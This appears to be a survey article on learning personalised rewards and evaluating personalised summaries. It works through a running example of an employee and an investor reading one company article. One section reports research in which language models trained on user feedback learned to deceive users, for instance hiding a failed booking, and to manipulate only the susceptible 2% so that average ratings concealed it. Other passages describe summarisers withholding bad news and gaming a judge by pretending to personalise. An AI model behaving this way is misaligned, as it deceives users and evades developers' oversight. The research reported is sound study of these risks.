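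These results are the best evidence that noisy user feedback can produce a useful reward model. But the tests mostly measure whether a model can identify answers that are correct or that other people preferred. The results therefore show that users' reactions contain information about general quality, but they don't show that the reward model learned anything about users' wishes that labellers would have missed.

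The results also depended heavily on the filtering. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. In tests with dangerous requests, a smaller version of their reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. But when requests were harmless, the correction reduced how often the model preferred the helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

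Researchers interpret users' follow-up messages differently. Liu and colleagues treat a request for missing information as a complaint. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, and Nie and colleagues count any message within ten minutes as a sign of engagement. If the employee reads a summary and asks "What about the recall?", she could be interested or annoyed. The developer has to decide how to interpret such messages before training begins, because the reward depends on it.

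### Rewarding behaviour without a reward model

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that recommends short videos on Kuaishou, an app with 400 million daily users. Its developers argue that training with only a reward model risks reward hacking, so they also used viewers' actual behaviour as a reward.

The new reward adjusted watch time for the length of each video, since people spend longer on a long video than on a short one they like equally well. In live tests on two versions of the app, time spent rose by 0.467% and 0.741%. The new system also had a different architecture, so these gains don't show how much the new reward contributed.

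Using behaviour directly as the reward removes one source of error, because there is no reward model to make wrong predictions. But watch time is still a proxy for what users want. If people watch videos they later regret, the system can learn to show them more of those videos, even with no prediction errors to exploit.

The approach is also harder to apply to summaries. A recommendation system chooses from existing videos that many people may already have watched, whereas a summariser writes a new text each time, so nobody has reacted to it. A developer would still need a reward model to score the many training summaries that no user sees. Reading time would need a similar correction for length, and even then a reader might spend longer on a summary because it was confusing.

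### Behaviour that people regret

Rewards based on users' reactions assume that what people do shows what they want. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examined this assumption in their 2022 paper *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. People often act on impulse and later wish they hadn't, so platforms that infer what users want from their behaviour can get it wrong, even if they aim only to improve users' welfare.

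In their model, a user has both impulsive and considered preferences. The impulsive ones can keep her scrolling when, on reflection, she would rather stop.

Suppose that, on reflection, a user values the first item in a feed at 5 and each later item at −1 because she has better things to do. After each item, she continues on impulse with probability p.

| Chance of continuing (p) | Average items viewed | Average value to her |
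|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, she views more than twice as many items, but the feed is worth only a quarter as much to her. At 0.9, she would be better off never opening it. If she realises this, she may quit altogether, which would surprise a developer who had seen only rising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement in their model can climb steadily and then collapse.

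They don't conclude that engagement is always bad. If the developer makes the items more valuable instead of harder to resist, people may view more of them and also be better off. Engagement data alone can't distinguish between the two changes. Seven of the eight versions of Meta's character chatbots released after their public launch increased engagement, but that doesn't show whether users were glad of the extra time they spent.

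For summaries, more time on the page may even indicate a less useful result, because people often read a summary to save time. A summariser rewarded for keeping an employee on the page could earn more reward by hinting at layoffs in the first sentence and giving the number only in the last. Asking readers a day later whether a summary was useful would better reflect their considered preferences, but few would answer.

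### Singling out easily influenced users

The studies so far treat harmful behaviour as something a system does to all users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could learn to manipulate only the users susceptible to manipulation. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. For example, a model could hide that a travel booking had failed.

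In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulated them, while behaving acceptably with the others.

Training favours manipulating only the 2% of users who reward it. Suppose a manipulative reply gains 1 point of reward from these users and loses 1 point with everyone else. Using it on everyone would lower the average reward by 0.96, so training would discourage it. Using it only on the 2% would raise the average by 0.02, which is enough for training to reinforce the behaviour, but a developer looking at average ratings could easily miss it.

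Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and filtering out harmful replies with other language models. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour but does not measure how often it would happen with real people.

A summariser can target particular readers only if its input includes something that tells them apart, such as each reader's history. With that history, if a few investors reliably reward good news, it could learn to leave an expected loss out of their summaries and include it in everyone else's.

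## A separate reward for each reader

A summariser that can distinguish between its readers could mislead some of them, but it could also tell employees about the layoffs and investors about the profits, which a single reward for everybody can't achieve.

Most of the reward models described so far compute r(document, summary), one score for each summary of a document. A reward model that also receives information about the reader computes r(document, summary, reader). It can give the summary that covers the layoffs and the recall an 8 for the employee and a 4 for the investor, so their comparisons no longer cancel out.

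The summariser needs this information too, or it would still write the same summaries for everybody. With the information and a KL penalty of strength 0.5, it would write each reader's favourite 98% of the time, so its summaries would be worth almost 8 on average to each reader instead of 6.

Feng and Jiang used a reward of this kind, with the description of the shopper as the third input. But most readers of summaries provide much less information about themselves than a history of reviews does.

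### Too little feedback from each reader

Readers react too rarely for a developer to train a reward model for each reader from that reader's reactions alone. Meta found that users left a heart on about one in a thousand replies. At that rate, about 90% of users who send 100 messages leave no hearts. The single-reader systems built before 2020 avoided this problem by asking the reader at least ten questions per topic, which is too many for someone who wants a quick summary.

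One solution is to pool feedback from similar readers. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts readers into a fixed number of groups and learns one reward for each group. It assigns each reader to the group whose reward best predicts that reader's choices, then trains a separate summariser for each group. If 500 readers in a group have each made one comparison, the group's reward model can learn from all 500 comparisons.

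The paper tests the method on the Reddit comparisons from the 2020 OpenAI experiment. The labellers in that experiment had learned to apply a single standard, so the data probably contains less real disagreement than a product's users would show.

### Personalised headlines from click histories

Reading histories are much more plentiful than ratings. In *PENS*, Ao, Wang and colleagues (2021) released data from 445,765 Microsoft News users, who had clicked on an average of about 75 articles each. They used it to train a system that writes a different headline for each reader, a very short personalised summary.

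The system first turns the headlines a reader has clicked into a list of numbers, called a user vector. It also turns any new headline into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match. Suppose the first number stands for jobs and the second for finance. The employee's vector is (0.9, 0.2) and the investor's is (0.2, 0.9). A headline about the layoffs, with the vector (1, 0), scores 0.9 for the employee and 0.2 for the investor, while one about the profits, with the vector (0, 1), scores 0.2 for the employee and 0.9 for the investor. In practice the numbers have no such labels, because the system learns them by predicting clicks.

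The headline writer then receives the article and the user vector, and the vector can change how much weight the writer gives each word of the article. Reinforcement learning trains the writer on the average of three scores. The first is the dot product between the user vector and the headline's vector. The second is the probability a language model assigns to the headline, as a measure of fluency. The third is the headline's ROUGE overlap with the three article sentences it matches best, as a proxy for accuracy and coverage.

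No reader in the training data had said what headline they wanted, so the match with their past clicks took the place of a personal target. Those clicks were on other articles, so they show which topics attract a reader but not directly what she wants to know about this one. Ao and colleagues hoped that personal headlines would arouse curiosity without becoming clickbait, but if a reader often clicks on clickbait, her user vector will reflect that habit.

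The accuracy score is also weak, since word overlap barely distinguishes 400 lost jobs from 4,000. *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation* (2025) argues that earlier systems did not adequately check whether their personalised headlines matched the facts. Its system gives more weight to key facts that resemble the reader's past clicks, and has an extra training stage for factual consistency.

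For the test set, Ao and colleagues recruited 103 native English speakers, all college students. Each looked through 1,000 headlines and marked at least 50 that interested them, which provided a reading history. Each then wrote their preferred headlines for 200 other articles after seeing only the body text. Professional editors removed headlines that were inaccurate, too short or too long. Each article went to about four people, so the test set contains several people's headlines for it. Such data is rare and useful, although two people may word a headline differently by chance even if they want the same information.

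### Making more varied histories

The training part of PENS has histories but no personal headlines. Chatterjee, Sonawane and colleagues (2025) also consider the histories too uniform, and in *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* they propose PerAugy, which makes new histories by mixing existing ones. It keeps the start of one reader's history and replaces later stretches with stretches from other readers' histories, keeping some of the original between replacements. An invented reader might browse yoga guides like Alice, then concert listings like Bob, then sports news like Joe.

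The histories also include personal headlines, and a headline Bob wrote may make no sense after Alice's yoga guides. PerAugy therefore often replaces such a headline with the sentence from its article that is closest in meaning to the reader's recent items.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested four programs that turn histories into user vectors. They measured how often each program ranked an article the reader had clicked above one she hadn't. Guessing would score 0.5. With the original data, the programs scored between 0.45 and 0.48. With PerAugy's histories, three scored 0.59 and the fourth 0.76. Histories written by language models generally did no better than the original data. When the researchers put the improved programs into two headline-writing systems, a measure of personalisation rose by 61% on average.

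Chatterjee and colleagues inserted headlines from the PENS test set into the training histories and evaluated the programs on the same 103 people, so part of the gain may come from this overlap. Mixing histories also adds no information about Alice. It can only train a program to make better use of the history she has.

### A hidden vector inferred from choices

Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning in 2024. It also represents each reader by a vector, but infers it from her choices between texts. One neural network reads a reader's past choices and estimates her vector, along with how uncertain the estimate is. A second network, the reward model, scores texts using that vector. Training adjusts both networks to make

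−log P(choices | vector) + λ × KL(estimate, prior)

as small as possible. The first term is the usual penalty for predicting choices badly. The second keeps the estimate close to a standard starting distribution (the prior), with λ setting how strongly. It is separate from the KL penalty on the summariser. A reader who has made few choices stays near the prior, and the estimate moves away as she makes more.

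For the company article, a vector with a single number, z, is enough to describe a reader. The layoffs are worth 3 + 2z, the profits 3 − 2z and the recall 3. At z = 1 these are the employee's values of 5, 1 and 3, and at z = −1 they are the investor's values of 1, 5 and 3. Suppose the reward model has learned from other people that z is 1 for half of readers and −1 for the other half. A new reader then prefers a summary covering the layoffs and the recall to one covering the profits and the recall. The employee would make this choice 98.2% of the time and the investor 1.8%, so the probability that the new reader's z is 1 rises from 50% to 98.2%.

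Most of the information here came from other readers' data, which reduced the possibilities to two. One choice was then enough to decide between them, whereas fitting three separate values would have taken many choices. Real readers are more varied and their feedback is noisier. If a reaction indicates the right type of reader only 60% of the time, a guess based on one reaction has a 40% chance of being wrong.

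### A profile written in words

A reader can't inspect or correct a hidden vector. Hyunji Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) replace the vector with text in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Their method, PLUS, uses two models. The first reads a user's past conversations and writes a short profile of her preferences and characteristics. The second is a reward model that uses the profile to predict how much she would like a possible answer. Reinforcement learning trains the profile writer while the reward model is also learning, so each adapts to the other.

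Two papers show how to reward a profile when nobody has written a correct profile to compare it with. *RLPF* (2024) gives the profile to a language model that doesn't change during training, and rewards the profile if the model can predict the user's later activities from it. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), the reward is the probability that another model, given the profile, assigns to the user's choice. Suppose the employee chose the summary of layoffs and the recall. With the profile "enjoys news", the model might give that choice a probability of 0.5, so the reward would be 0.5. With "works at the company and worries about job cuts", the reward might be 0.9. *PersRM-R1* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, to improve personalised reward models.

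Nam and colleagues report that PLUS made the reward model 11% to 77% more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A 77% gain is possible only if the ordinary model was right at most 56% of the time, so the largest gains must come from data on which a single reward was little better than guessing. When the researchers gave the profiles to GPT-4o, its answers beat its default answers in 72% of comparisons. These results are for chatbots, so they don't show how much a profile would improve a summary.

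### Adjusting a reader's weights after each summary

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) presents a system that summarises product reviews and learns from a score after every summary. It works in four steps.

1. It sorts review sentences into ten themes, called aspects, according to their meaning. A sentence can belong partly to several aspects.
2. It gives each reader a weight for every aspect. The weights add up to 1 and normally start equal.
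3. It picks sentences about the aspects with high weights, avoiding repetition, and a language model rewrites them as a summary.
4. The reader scores the summary from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies each weight by

exp(η × (score − usual score) × the aspect's share of the summary)

It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again, keeping each above a small minimum. The constant η sets how fast it learns, and the usual score is a running average of the reader's earlier scores.

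In the company article, suppose the aspects are the layoffs, the recall and the profits, each with a weight of 1/3. A summary devotes 60% of its space to the layoffs, 30% to the recall and 10% to the profits. Both readers usually give summaries a 0.5, and η is 2. The employee gives this summary a 0.9 and the investor gives it a 0.1.

| | Layoffs | Recall | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
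| Employee, after scoring 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Investor, after scoring 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

One summary has moved the two readers' weights in opposite directions. But the score covers the whole text, so the system needs scores for summaries with a different balance of content to identify which part the employee liked. The learned weights only determine which evidence goes to the language model that writes the summaries, and the model itself never changes.

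Roy and colleagues tested the system on Amazon reviews of beauty products, using simulated readers whose true weights they knew. After 100 rounds of feedback from each of ten readers, they froze the learned weights and had the system select evidence for 50 new products. They then measured the cosine similarity between the true weights and the mix of aspects in the evidence, where 1 means identical proportions. The similarity averaged 0.742 with the learned weights and 0.513 with equal weights.

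That test favours the system because the simulated readers' preferences used the same ten aspects as the learner. Roy and colleagues also tested the system with more independent feedback, comparing it with a version that never updated its weights. When a different language-processing model defined the aspects and scored the evidence, learning raised the average score by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-5-mini played five shoppers, the gain was 0.022 (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.049). In a third test, the gain was under 0.002, but the starting weights were already almost right.

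Separately, 61 people, recruited through personal contacts, read summaries of film and television reviews. In each comparison, they were given a viewing scenario and chose between a summary tailored to it and a generic one. They chose the tailored summary in 181 of 259 comparisons (69.9%) and rated it 3.92 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.10 for the generic one. This supports the idea that people find a summary more useful when it fits a known purpose. But the system hadn't learned from their feedback, and the scenarios weren't necessarily their own wishes, so the study doesn't show that the system can discover what a real reader wants.

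### Asking about unstated preferences

A summariser can also ask users what they want. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models ask the right questions. In the summarising task, GPT-4o played a user with a text and three hidden preferences. One text was about a dog that had survived being hit by a car and buried. The user wanted the summary to favour the medical details over the emotional story, emphasise fundraising, and fully cover a similar case involving a cat.

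The model under test asked one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and wrote a new summary after each answer. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each summary met all three preferences, and the conversation ended as soon as one did. The success rate ranged from 44% for Mistral-7B on patents to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B on physics papers, and was between 53% and 80% on news articles. The four models were small or inexpensive, and newer models have since replaced them, so these rates probably understate what is now possible.

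The design may also have made the task too easy. The judge checked up to ten summaries per conversation and one success was enough, whereas a real summariser would have no signal for when to stop asking. The judge was not very reliable. In a check on a related question-answering task, it followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

The simulated user normally only answered questions. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let it comment on draft summaries instead, success rose from 64–80% to 80–100% for the two models they tested. People may find it easier to notice what is wrong with a draft than to list their preferences in advance. But commenting takes effort, and Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that ordinary users would do it often.

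### How well reward models predict individual choices

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell what a particular person would prefer. It is built from 2,830 questions, each from a different person and each with a list of points that the person wanted an answer to address. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them, and the reward model had to pick the first.

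The researchers intended the two answers to differ only in how well they suited the person. Human annotators rated the better-suited answers at about 4.9 out of 5 for covering the person's points and the others at about 1.5. But they also rated the others around half a point lower for helpfulness, so general quality partly indicates which answer is the right choice.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The oracle is Gemini-3-Flash, given the person's list of points. The last four rows are reward models that Ma and colleagues trained themselves, with 8 billion or 3 billion parameters.

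| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash without the list or a profile | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Variational preference learning with profile, 8B | 62.7 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry without profile, 8B | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| Variational preference learning with profile, 3B | 55.9 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry without profile, 3B | 69.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |

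The best score, 75.94%, came from a general model that had no information about the person, and it was about 23 points below the oracle's. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal wishes, such as clear and practical advice, are also what most people want. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it had written the answers. The oracle's result shows that a model can choose correctly when given the person's wishes, so most of the remaining difficulty is in finding out what they are.

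Variational preference learning did better than the ordinary method with the larger model but much worse with the smaller one. The test wasn't fair to it, though, because there was only one question per person. The method couldn't learn from a series of each person's choices, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt it to use a profile instead.

They also tried giving general reward models the person's earlier questions, which lowered accuracy. When another model first used the history to predict what the person would want from the current answer, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. A reader's history may need to be turned into this kind of prediction before it is useful. For example, knowing that someone has read 20 articles about house prices isn't enough to work out which facts she wants from an article about layoffs.

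Higher accuracy on the test didn't reliably lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model with each of six general reward models, using no KL penalty, and had another model judge the answers against each person's list. Training with the least accurate reward model led to the second-best answers, and training with two of the others left the language model worse than when it started. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained model was 0.37, higher than for the two older tests they compared, but six cases are weak evidence.

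### New readers and changing interests

A personal reward is of little use to a new reader. Variational preference learning starts with an estimate of the reader's preferences near the average and adjusts it as evidence comes in, so at first new readers should get roughly what a general summariser would give them. Nam and colleagues report that with new users and new topics, PLUS did 25% better than the best earlier personalised reward model. PLUS can also learn from ordinary conversations, which a user may have had long before she rates anything.

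Interests also change. The employee may find a new job but keep her shares in the company, and then read as an investor. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that such changes make fixed descriptions of a person unrealistic, and that a system should follow the sequence of what she reads and skips. Roy and colleagues tested PREFER with a simulated reader whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. It adapted to the change, but with a delay.

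The simulated reader scored every summary, but a real reader might react to only one in a thousand, and her interests could change several times between reactions. Faster updating doesn't solve this, because it also makes the system respond more strongly to a single careless score.

### Guessed traits and narrowing summaries

When a model infers what a reader wants from similar readers, it is guessing, and the guess can be a stereotype. In the example with one hidden number, the model treated a reader who picked the layoffs once as an employee who hardly cares about profits, but she might be a journalist who needs both. Training can even reward such guesses when they help a model predict choices. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes user profiles and sometimes added a list of jobs the user might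 like, to steer the reward model towards the right decision. The researchers added a penalty on the profile's format in response.

Written profiles offer a more direct remedy, since the journalist could read "employee, not interested in profits" and correct it. Nam and colleagues count this transparency and control among the main strengths of PLUS. But the remedy only works if people check their profiles, and someone who never presses a thumbs-up button may not edit a profile either. The reward model's scores must also reflect the correction, which a developer can test by changing a profile and checking whether the scores change as they should.

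A separate reward for each reader could also mean that readers hear only about what they already like. If the employee's summaries stop mentioning profits, she has no chance to react to them, and the system gets no sign that she has become interested. Roy and colleagues saw something similar when their simulated reader's interests changed. The version of PREFER that always chose the highest-scoring sentences recovered poorly, while a version that added some randomness gradually shifted to the new aspect. However, the randomness fills some of each summary with things the reader probably doesn't want.

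Randomness helps a system discover new interests, but it doesn't protect the investor who rewards good news and would rather not read about an expected loss. A summariser trained on a perfect model of her reactions would leave the loss out. She could write in her profile that she wants bad news too, if she realises she has been missing it. A developer could instead require every summary to include certain facts, but would then have to choose those facts on behalf of all readers.

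## How to tell whether a personalised summary is right

A developer can test a summary meant for everyone by showing it to a sample of people and counting how many prefer it to another one. With personalised summaries, somebody has to judge whether each one suits its reader.

Personalised summaries can't be checked against a correct answer shared by all readers, and few readers have ever written the summary they wanted. The PENS headlines, which 103 students wrote to suit their own tastes, are a rare exception. Other people can't easily judge on a reader's behalf because, as Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, outside annotators have no direct access to that reader's preferences.

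An automatic judge that could reliably score any summary for any reader would be the personal reward that is still missing, because a developer could train the summariser on its scores. Existing tests of personalisation are therefore proxies too, and a summariser can do well on them without giving readers what they want.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the two readers of the company article each write the summary they want. The employee's covers the layoffs and the recall, and the investor's covers the profits and the recall. A developer could then score each generated summary by its overlap with the reader's own. *Accuracy is not enough* (Vansh, Rank and colleagues, 2023) argues that these scores don't measure personalisation.

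A system could give both readers the same summary and still get full marks for coverage or for precision. A summary of all three items would get full marks for coverage because it would contain everything that either reader wanted, but each would have to read about an extra item. A summary covering only the recall would get full marks for precision because it would contain nothing that either reader didn't want, but it would omit half of what each wanted.

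A score that combines coverage and precision is better. Their harmonic mean, the usual formula, is 0.8 and 0.67 for these two summaries, and 1 for a summary with exactly the items the reader wanted. In practice no system matches a reader's summary exactly, so a well-written general summary can still score higher than a clumsy personalised one.

### Comparing the differences between readers

Vansh and colleagues proposed a measure called EGISES. It tests whether a system's summaries differ between readers as much as the summaries those readers wanted. For each pair of readers, it takes the distance between the two wanted summaries and the distance between the two generated ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It then divides the smaller by the larger:

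ratio = min(wanted distance, generated distance) / max(wanted distance, generated distance)

Suppose the summaries that the employee and the investor wanted are 0.6 apart.

| Distance between the generated summaries | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |

A system that gives every reader the same summary gets a ratio of 0, and exaggerating the differences between readers also lowers the ratio. The full measure multiplies each distance by a weight that depends on how far the summaries are from the article, then averages the ratios over readers and articles. EGISES is 1 minus that average, so a lower EGISES is better.

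The ratio measures only how different the summaries are. If the employee got a summary of the chief executive's career and the investor got one of the company's history, and the two were 0.6 apart, the ratio would be 1. It would also be 1 if the system sent each reader the other's preferred summary.

Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on EGISES, prove in *PerSEval* that this problem is general. They treat the article and the summaries as points in space, and rotate the generated summaries around the article. The rotation doesn't change the summaries' distances from the article or from each other, so EGISES stays the same, but it can move the summaries closer to what the readers wanted or further from it. They conclude that EGISES measures responsiveness, which is necessary but not sufficient for personalisation.

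### Adding a penalty for inaccuracy

Vansh and colleagues also proposed subtracting a penalty based on EGISES from a system's accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues object that an accurate system that doesn't adapt its summaries to readers can then get the same score as an inaccurate one that does. The score can also be negative for a system with reasonable accuracy.

Their own measure, PerSEval, starts from responsiveness and reduces it when the summaries are inaccurate:

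PerSEval = responsiveness × accuracy factor

Responsiveness is the weighted average of the ratios above, before subtracting it from 1. High accuracy can't raise the score above it, because the accuracy factor is at most 1. With the settings in the paper, the factor is approximately

1 − 1 / (1 + 1,000 × exp(−50 × (P + Q)))

P is a penalty that grows with the distance between the system's best summary of an article and the one that reader wanted. Q penalises a summary for being less accurate than the system's best summary of the same article. Both range from 0 to 1. The factor is almost 1 when P + Q is 0, but falls to 0.87 when the sum is 0.1 and to 0.04 when it is 0.2.

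Q is meant to detect systems that serve one reader well and the others badly, but it can penalise a summary far too heavily. It divides the summary's shortfall by the average shortfall for that article, so only relative differences matter. Suppose the employee's summary is 0.30 away from the one she wanted, and the investor's is 0.31 away from hers. With only two readers, the investor's shortfall is always twice the average, which makes Q almost 1 and her accuracy factor almost 0, while the employee's factor is almost 1. The investor's factor would be no lower if her summary were 0.9 away.

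Dasgupta and colleagues report that the best version of PerSEval has a correlation of 0.73 with the judgements of 169 graduate students. Each student saw six pairs of headlines for one news article. Two PENS readers had written one pair, and the other five came from different systems. The student rated how similar the two headlines in each pair were, from 1 to 6, without knowing which pair people had written.

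The researchers put these ratings into the formula for responsiveness in place of the automatic distances. The students didn't judge accuracy, so that part of the "human" score came from automatic measures. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.79, depending on which measure was used. The researchers also chose the constant that the 50 in the formula comes from because it gave the highest correlation with these ratings.

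The survey therefore supports PerSEval's way of measuring differences between summaries. It doesn't show that a high score means the reader is satisfied, because no student said what they wanted or received a summary meant for them.

In tests on ten systems, the five built for personalisation came last, but the other five had an unfair advantage. They couldn't use reading histories, so the researchers added each reader's own headline to the article as a title, and the systems only had to repeat it. The best of them still scored only 0.195 on the preferred version of PerSEval, while the personalised systems scored between 0.013 and 0.051.

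The accuracy penalty barely changed the order of the systems. On the preferred version, the rank correlation between EGISES and PerSEval was 0.99. The order also stayed the same when the researchers used only a fifth of the articles.

Chatterjee and colleagues used PerSEval to measure the average gain of 61% they reported for their mixed reading histories. With scores this low, a large percentage gain can be a small absolute improvement. For example, a 61% rise from 0.05 would only reach 0.08.

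### Judges that reward the appearance of personalisation

EGISES and PerSEval both require summaries that readers wrote for themselves. When these are not available, researchers often use a large language model to judge how well a text suits a user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether a system with no information about the user can still get high scores from such a judge.

A model with 27 billion parameters answered 100 ordinary requests. In one version, it was told to write as if it knew the user well, but was given no information about anyone. In another, it was told simply to be warm. A much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, also provided answers. Another language model then rated every answer for quality and personalisation. When rating personalisation, it was given no information about the user, a random set of traits, or a detailed description of an invented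 person.

| Answers from | Quality | Personalisation, no information | Personalisation, random traits | Personalisation, invented person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Large model, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Large model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Small model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The paper's introduction gives only the rise from 0.81 to 1.78, which comes from the last column. That column needs caution, because the introduction describes the scale as running from 1 to 10, which makes an average of 0.81 impossible. The largest effect is in the column where the judge had no information and could only go by appearances. The rise from 4.87 to 5.48 is smaller but more worrying, because the judge had a set of traits to check the answers against and still scored the pretence higher.

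The judge also counted quality as personalisation. Neither model had any information about the users, yet the large one scored higher than the small one in all three personalisation columns.

A summariser trained on such a judge could learn to begin "As an employee, you'll want to know" and then summarise the article exactly as it would for anyone else.

### Assigning preferences at random

Spohn and colleagues designed a test, also called APM, in which pretending doesn't help. It uses simulated users whose writing differs, for example in how enthusiastic or anxious it sounds. The researchers randomly assign what each kind of user wants from an answer. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers, and in another they might want the opposite.

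A judge scores only narrow traits, such as how persuasive an answer is. The test then multiplies each score by the user's preference for that trait, which is positive if she wants it and negative if she wants the opposite, and adds up the results:

reward = sum over traits of (preference × judge's score)

Suppose the judge is biased and gives nearly every answer an 8 for persuasiveness. For an answer with that score, a user with a preference of 1 gives a reward of 8, and a user with a preference of −1 gives −8. The two preferences are equally likely, so the average reward is 0. This holds for every trait, however biased the judge is, as long as the random preferences don't depend on the answers. Any system that ignores the user therefore has an expected reward of 0. If preferences are equally likely to point either way, it also has an even chance of beating another such system, leaving ties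 aside.

A system that adapts to its users can earn a higher reward. If its answers score 8 for persuasiveness when the user wants persuasion and 3 when the user doesn't, its average reward is (8 − 3) / 2 = 2.5.

In the experiments, each system could learn the random rules from the reactions of 4,000 simulated users. It was then tested on 1,000 new users, with two earlier messages from each. The best method used a classifier to predict from these messages which trait the user cared about most and whether they wanted more or less of it, then told the language model to write that way. With the 27-billion-parameter model, this method beat the unpersonalised version in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With four earlier messages, it won 69%. When the researchers gave the model the user's strongest preference directly, it won 74%, so part of the difficulty lay in working out what the user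 wanted.

The test's randomness makes it fair but also unlike real life. People who write short messages may well tend to like short answers, but a system gains nothing in APM by relying on such a pattern. A low score therefore doesn't mean that real users would be dissatisfied, and a high score shows that a system can learn arbitrary rules from simulated feedback, but not that it can identify what real people want. Spohn and colleagues explain that collecting real judgements for all their experiments would have been too expensive.

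APM also tests style, using a fixed list of ten traits, but the employee and the investor want different facts. A version for summaries could randomly assign readers topics instead of traits. The guarantee covers only systems that ignore the user, so a judge that recognises persuasive writing better than gentle writing can still favour one personalised system over another.

Real readers could provide a similar safeguard if each also rated a summary meant for somebody else. Suppose the employee and the investor each rate their own summary 8 and the other's 4, a gap of 4. If the employee's summary were better written and both readers rated it 1 point higher, the employee's gap would grow to 5 and the investor's would shrink to 3, so the average gap would still be 4. General quality cancels out here too, and the preferences come from real people. But readers who haven't seen the article would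 still miss some omissions and invented facts.

### What real users noticed

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested a system called MyScholarQA, first with simulated users and then with real ones. It answers a researcher's question with a report that draws together many scientific papers. The system infers a profile of the researcher from papers they choose, then proposes actions, such as adding a section on a certain topic. The researcher can edit the profile and the proposed actions before the system writes the report.

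For the first test, the researchers paired questions with computer scientists' papers to simulate users, and had a language model judge the results. The judge found that 97% of the statements in MyScholarQA's profiles agreed with the papers they cited. When the judge was shown a user's profile, it chose the personalised actions over general ones more than 90% of the time. MyScholarQA's reports scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures and came second on a fourth, although one of those systems had answered only ten questions.

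Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who already used such tools. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own and spent 90 minutes with the system. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and parts of reports that they judged. One author read all 1,044 judgements, sorted the complaints and found nine common faults that the first test had missed.

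| Part of the system | Fault | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something from a few papers to all of the user's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | States a convention of the field as if it were personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a contrast that misrepresents the user | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
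| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of what the action required | 22.8% |

The frequencies are presumably shares of the disliked outputs of each kind, since users liked most of what they saw. Some rarer faults would be hard to find without asking the user, such as a statement in a profile that is accurate but unimportant to her.

The researchers also tested whether language models could predict these complaints. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style. Four language models received the same material as the user, plus a definition of the fault and six examples, and had to predict whether she had liked the output. Always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time, and none of the models did significantly better.

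So the judges couldn't replace the users, but they may still have learned something about the users' preferences. A judge that correctly classified 65% of the liked outputs and 65% of the disliked ones would be better than chance, yet it would score below the two thirds achieved by always giving the same answer. Giving the judges more or fewer examples made little difference, but Balepur and colleagues accept that other instructions, or a reward model trained on more data, might work better.

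Few researchers check their systems with users. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Only two included studies with real end users. Seventeen used language models as judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

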